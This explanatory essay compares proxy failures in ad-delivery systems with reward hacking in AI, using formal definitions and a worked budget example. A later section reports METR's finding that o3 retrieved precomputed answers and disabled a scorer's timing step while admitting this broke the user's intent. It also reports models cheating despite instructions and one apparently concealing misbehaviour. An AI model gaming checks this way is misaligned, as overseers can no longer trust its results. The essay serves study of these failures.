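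The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Advertisers can change theirs or switch the campaign off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when this helps. If a robot might destroy things for no gain, a person's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by naming the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use, and revising the list as circumstances change. This works only if the person can see the state of the world and the robot acts slowly enough for them to respond.

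Advertisers have the off switch that the theory recommends and can react in minutes, but they do not always know when to use it because the information they need often comes too late or not at all.

Another remedy in the paper is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes. Meta's old cap on spending for existing customers partly did this by keeping the system from moving the whole budget away from new customers.

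### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for how to act, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are its expected totals on two measures. The two measures are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

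$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let $J_1$ count sign-ups and $J_2$ count customers. Policy $\pi$ spends £10,000 on group B (the people who need a language for work), and $\pi'$ spends it on group A (the people who like free trials). Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ from 500 to 2,000 but lowers $J_2$ from 100 to 40, so sign-ups are a hackable proxy for customers. If only 5% of group B's sign-ups became customers, both measures would be higher under $\pi'$.

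That agreement can easily break, for example if we add a group C, whose sign-ups cost £10 and become customers 3.5% of the time, and keep group B at 5%.

| How the company spends £10,000 | Sign-ups | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on group A | 2,000 | 40 |
| All on group C | 1,000 | 35 |
| All on group B | 500 | 25 |
| £4,000 on A and £6,000 on B | 1,100 | 31 |

Ranking by sign-ups puts the three single-group options in the correct order. But once the system can split the budget, it puts the mixture above group C, even though the mixture brings in fewer customers. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. With a finite list of policies, some less exact proxy is always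 unhackable. But a delivery system can divide money among millions of people in countless ways, so almost every proxy an advertiser could choose is hackable.

A system that maximises sign-ups in this table would still serve the advertiser's goal, because it would spend everything on group A, which also brings in the most customers. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and say their definition is arguably too strict.

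*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that compares the optimised result with a baseline policy, such as how people normally drive. The proxy first has to be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the goal under the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the test as

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the goal, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy according to the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline. Suppose the language company used to split its budget equally between groups A and B. At group B's original rate of 20%, that brought in 70 customers, and the optimised campaign brings in 40, so this is reward hacking. At 5%, the equal split brings in about 33 and the optimised campaign is an improvement.

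This definition is closer to what an advertiser would want to know, but it is hard to apply to the measured cases. The Meta click experiment and the survey experiment each compared two optimised campaigns, and neither included unoptimised ads. The 2011 banner study did compare click-trained models with random choice and found no reliable difference. But clicks in that study were so loosely connected to purchases that they might not qualify as a reasonable proxy.

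### What supports the analogy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the difficulty of specifying rewards for AI to the principal-agent problem in economics, where one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. Advertisers are in that position because they give a powerful optimiser an incomplete goal and see little besides the totals. Those totals can improve while the outcome gets worse, as happened with the language company's sign-ups.

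The software doesn't need to intend any of this. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza describes a theory that peacocks' tails grew because peahens preferred large ones, which may once have been a good sign of health. Evolution kept enlarging the tails until they became a burden, though no peacock was trying to cheat. Braganza also describes a "proxy treadmill", on which people keep adding measures to repair the failures of earlier ones. Advertisers who have moved from clicks to purchases, then to purchase values, and then to predicted incremental purchases are doing something similar.

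AI safety researchers worry most that a stronger optimiser makes a flawed goal more dangerous, but the advertising evidence for this is weak. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rises along with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. They also cite a study in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The best advertising experiments change the target and leave the optimiser's strength roughly the same. They show that aiming at the wrong event costs money, but not that the cost grows as the platform's models improve.

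Meta could test this by running a weaker and a stronger prediction model on the same counted event and measuring the incremental profit from each. No such test seems to be public.

### What counts against it

Most advertising losses are limited and reversible. A shop that wasted $1,000 on ads to loyal customers can stop the campaign tomorrow and still have its products, its staff and most of its money. AI safety researchers worry about systems that prevent anyone from stopping them, and nothing in the advertising cases resembles this. Some people can't undo their losses, such as women who never saw a job ad, but these losses are still far from catastrophic.

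Advertisers can also leave. Braganza points out that competitive markets limit proxy failure, because a firm whose internal measures led it to make useless products wouldn't survive. This check is weaker when customers can't tell that a product is failing, as with eBay's search ads, or when the seller faces little competition, as with Google's text ads.

The most important difference may be that the advertiser doesn't own the optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot works for a single principal, who might be its user, its designer or a company. An ad system has at least two principals: Meta, which builds and runs it, and the advertiser, who pays for it. If a platform chooses bidding software that protects the platform's revenue, the software may be doing what its owner wants. That would be a conflict of interest, which would remain even if someone solved the problem of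 specifying goals. Several of the complaints in this case, including the removal of controls and the inflated estimates of reach, concern this kind of conflict, so they provide little evidence about whether optimisers misunderstand their instructions.

### A language model that could tell it was cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more troubling failure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched for the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure its true running time. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

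METR contrasts this with an AI that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Skalse and colleagues describe the boat spinning in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course. The AI had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. Ad delivery systems are much more like that AI than like o3. The published descriptions of these systems include predictions, prices and records of behaviour, but no model of what the advertiser hopes to gain.

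This makes the advertising problem easier in one respect. When an ad system misses the goal because its target is poor, a better target can fix the problem, as the survey experiment showed. Understanding the goal wasn't enough to stop o3 from cheating. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs even when METR told it to solve the task as intended or not to cheat.

The type of cheating also differed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms that researchers shouldn't combine into one rate. One is interfering with the scoring environment, as o3 did. Another is neglecting qualities that nobody measures, which fits the worthless leads. The delivery systems found people who produced conversions cheaply under the existing rules, and nothing in the advertising cases suggests that the systems rewrote their own conversion counts.

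The two fields have a similar measurement problem. METR (2026) later tried to estimate the length, in hours of skilled human work, of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. An advertiser choosing between attributed and incremental purchases can face a gap just as large, as the shop did with its loyal customers.

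METR could examine individual attempts and label the cheating, but an advertiser can't do this for individual purchases. METR also saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its misbehaviour, while there is no evidence that an ad system has done that.

Outsiders can now compare how often AI models cheat, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nobody seems to publish a comparable table showing what share of each advertising platform's counted conversions its ads caused.

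### Targets, inspection and reports

Complaints about black-box advertising often combine three problems that can occur separately. The advertiser may have chosen a poor target, it can't inspect the system, and it relies on the platform's own reports.

A poor target does damage even in a system that anyone can inspect. The autobidding formula fits on one line, and the language company could understand it and still lose money by asking for sign-ups. Neundorf and Öztürk, by contrast, used a better target to cut the cost of a completed Spanish survey by 95% without learning anything about how Meta's model worked.

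When the target is good, being unable to inspect the system mostly limits what the advertiser can learn. The language company can count its own sign-ups accurately and still not know whether its office ad was more persuasive than its beach ad or just reached better prospects. Researchers had to make pictures almost invisible to show that Facebook's software was classifying them. Access to the model might not help the company much, because a model with a trillion parameters is hard to interpret. A detailed breakdown of who saw each ad would be more useful, though it would raise privacy problems.

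Reports can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the target or the model, as Facebook's video viewing times were. Advertisers can guard against some of these errors by keeping their own records, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. eBay, for example, could count its clicks and sales accurately but still badly overestimated the return on its ads.

The problems are hardest to notice when the report counts the same event that the system maximises, because more optimisation then always looks like better performance. A report of sign-ups would make group A look four times as good as group B every week. A separate count of paying customers would expose the mistake, even if the target stayed the same and the software stayed secret.

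Independent checks have limits in AI evaluation too. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks itself, but it relied on OpenAI for information about incidents inside the company. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR says the company's review did not change the conclusions. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

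METR adds that it could worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An ad system could produce a similar result without intending to hide anything. If the roofing company deletes the obviously fake forms and reports the rest to Google as good leads, the system will learn to find more people and bots whose forms pass the check.
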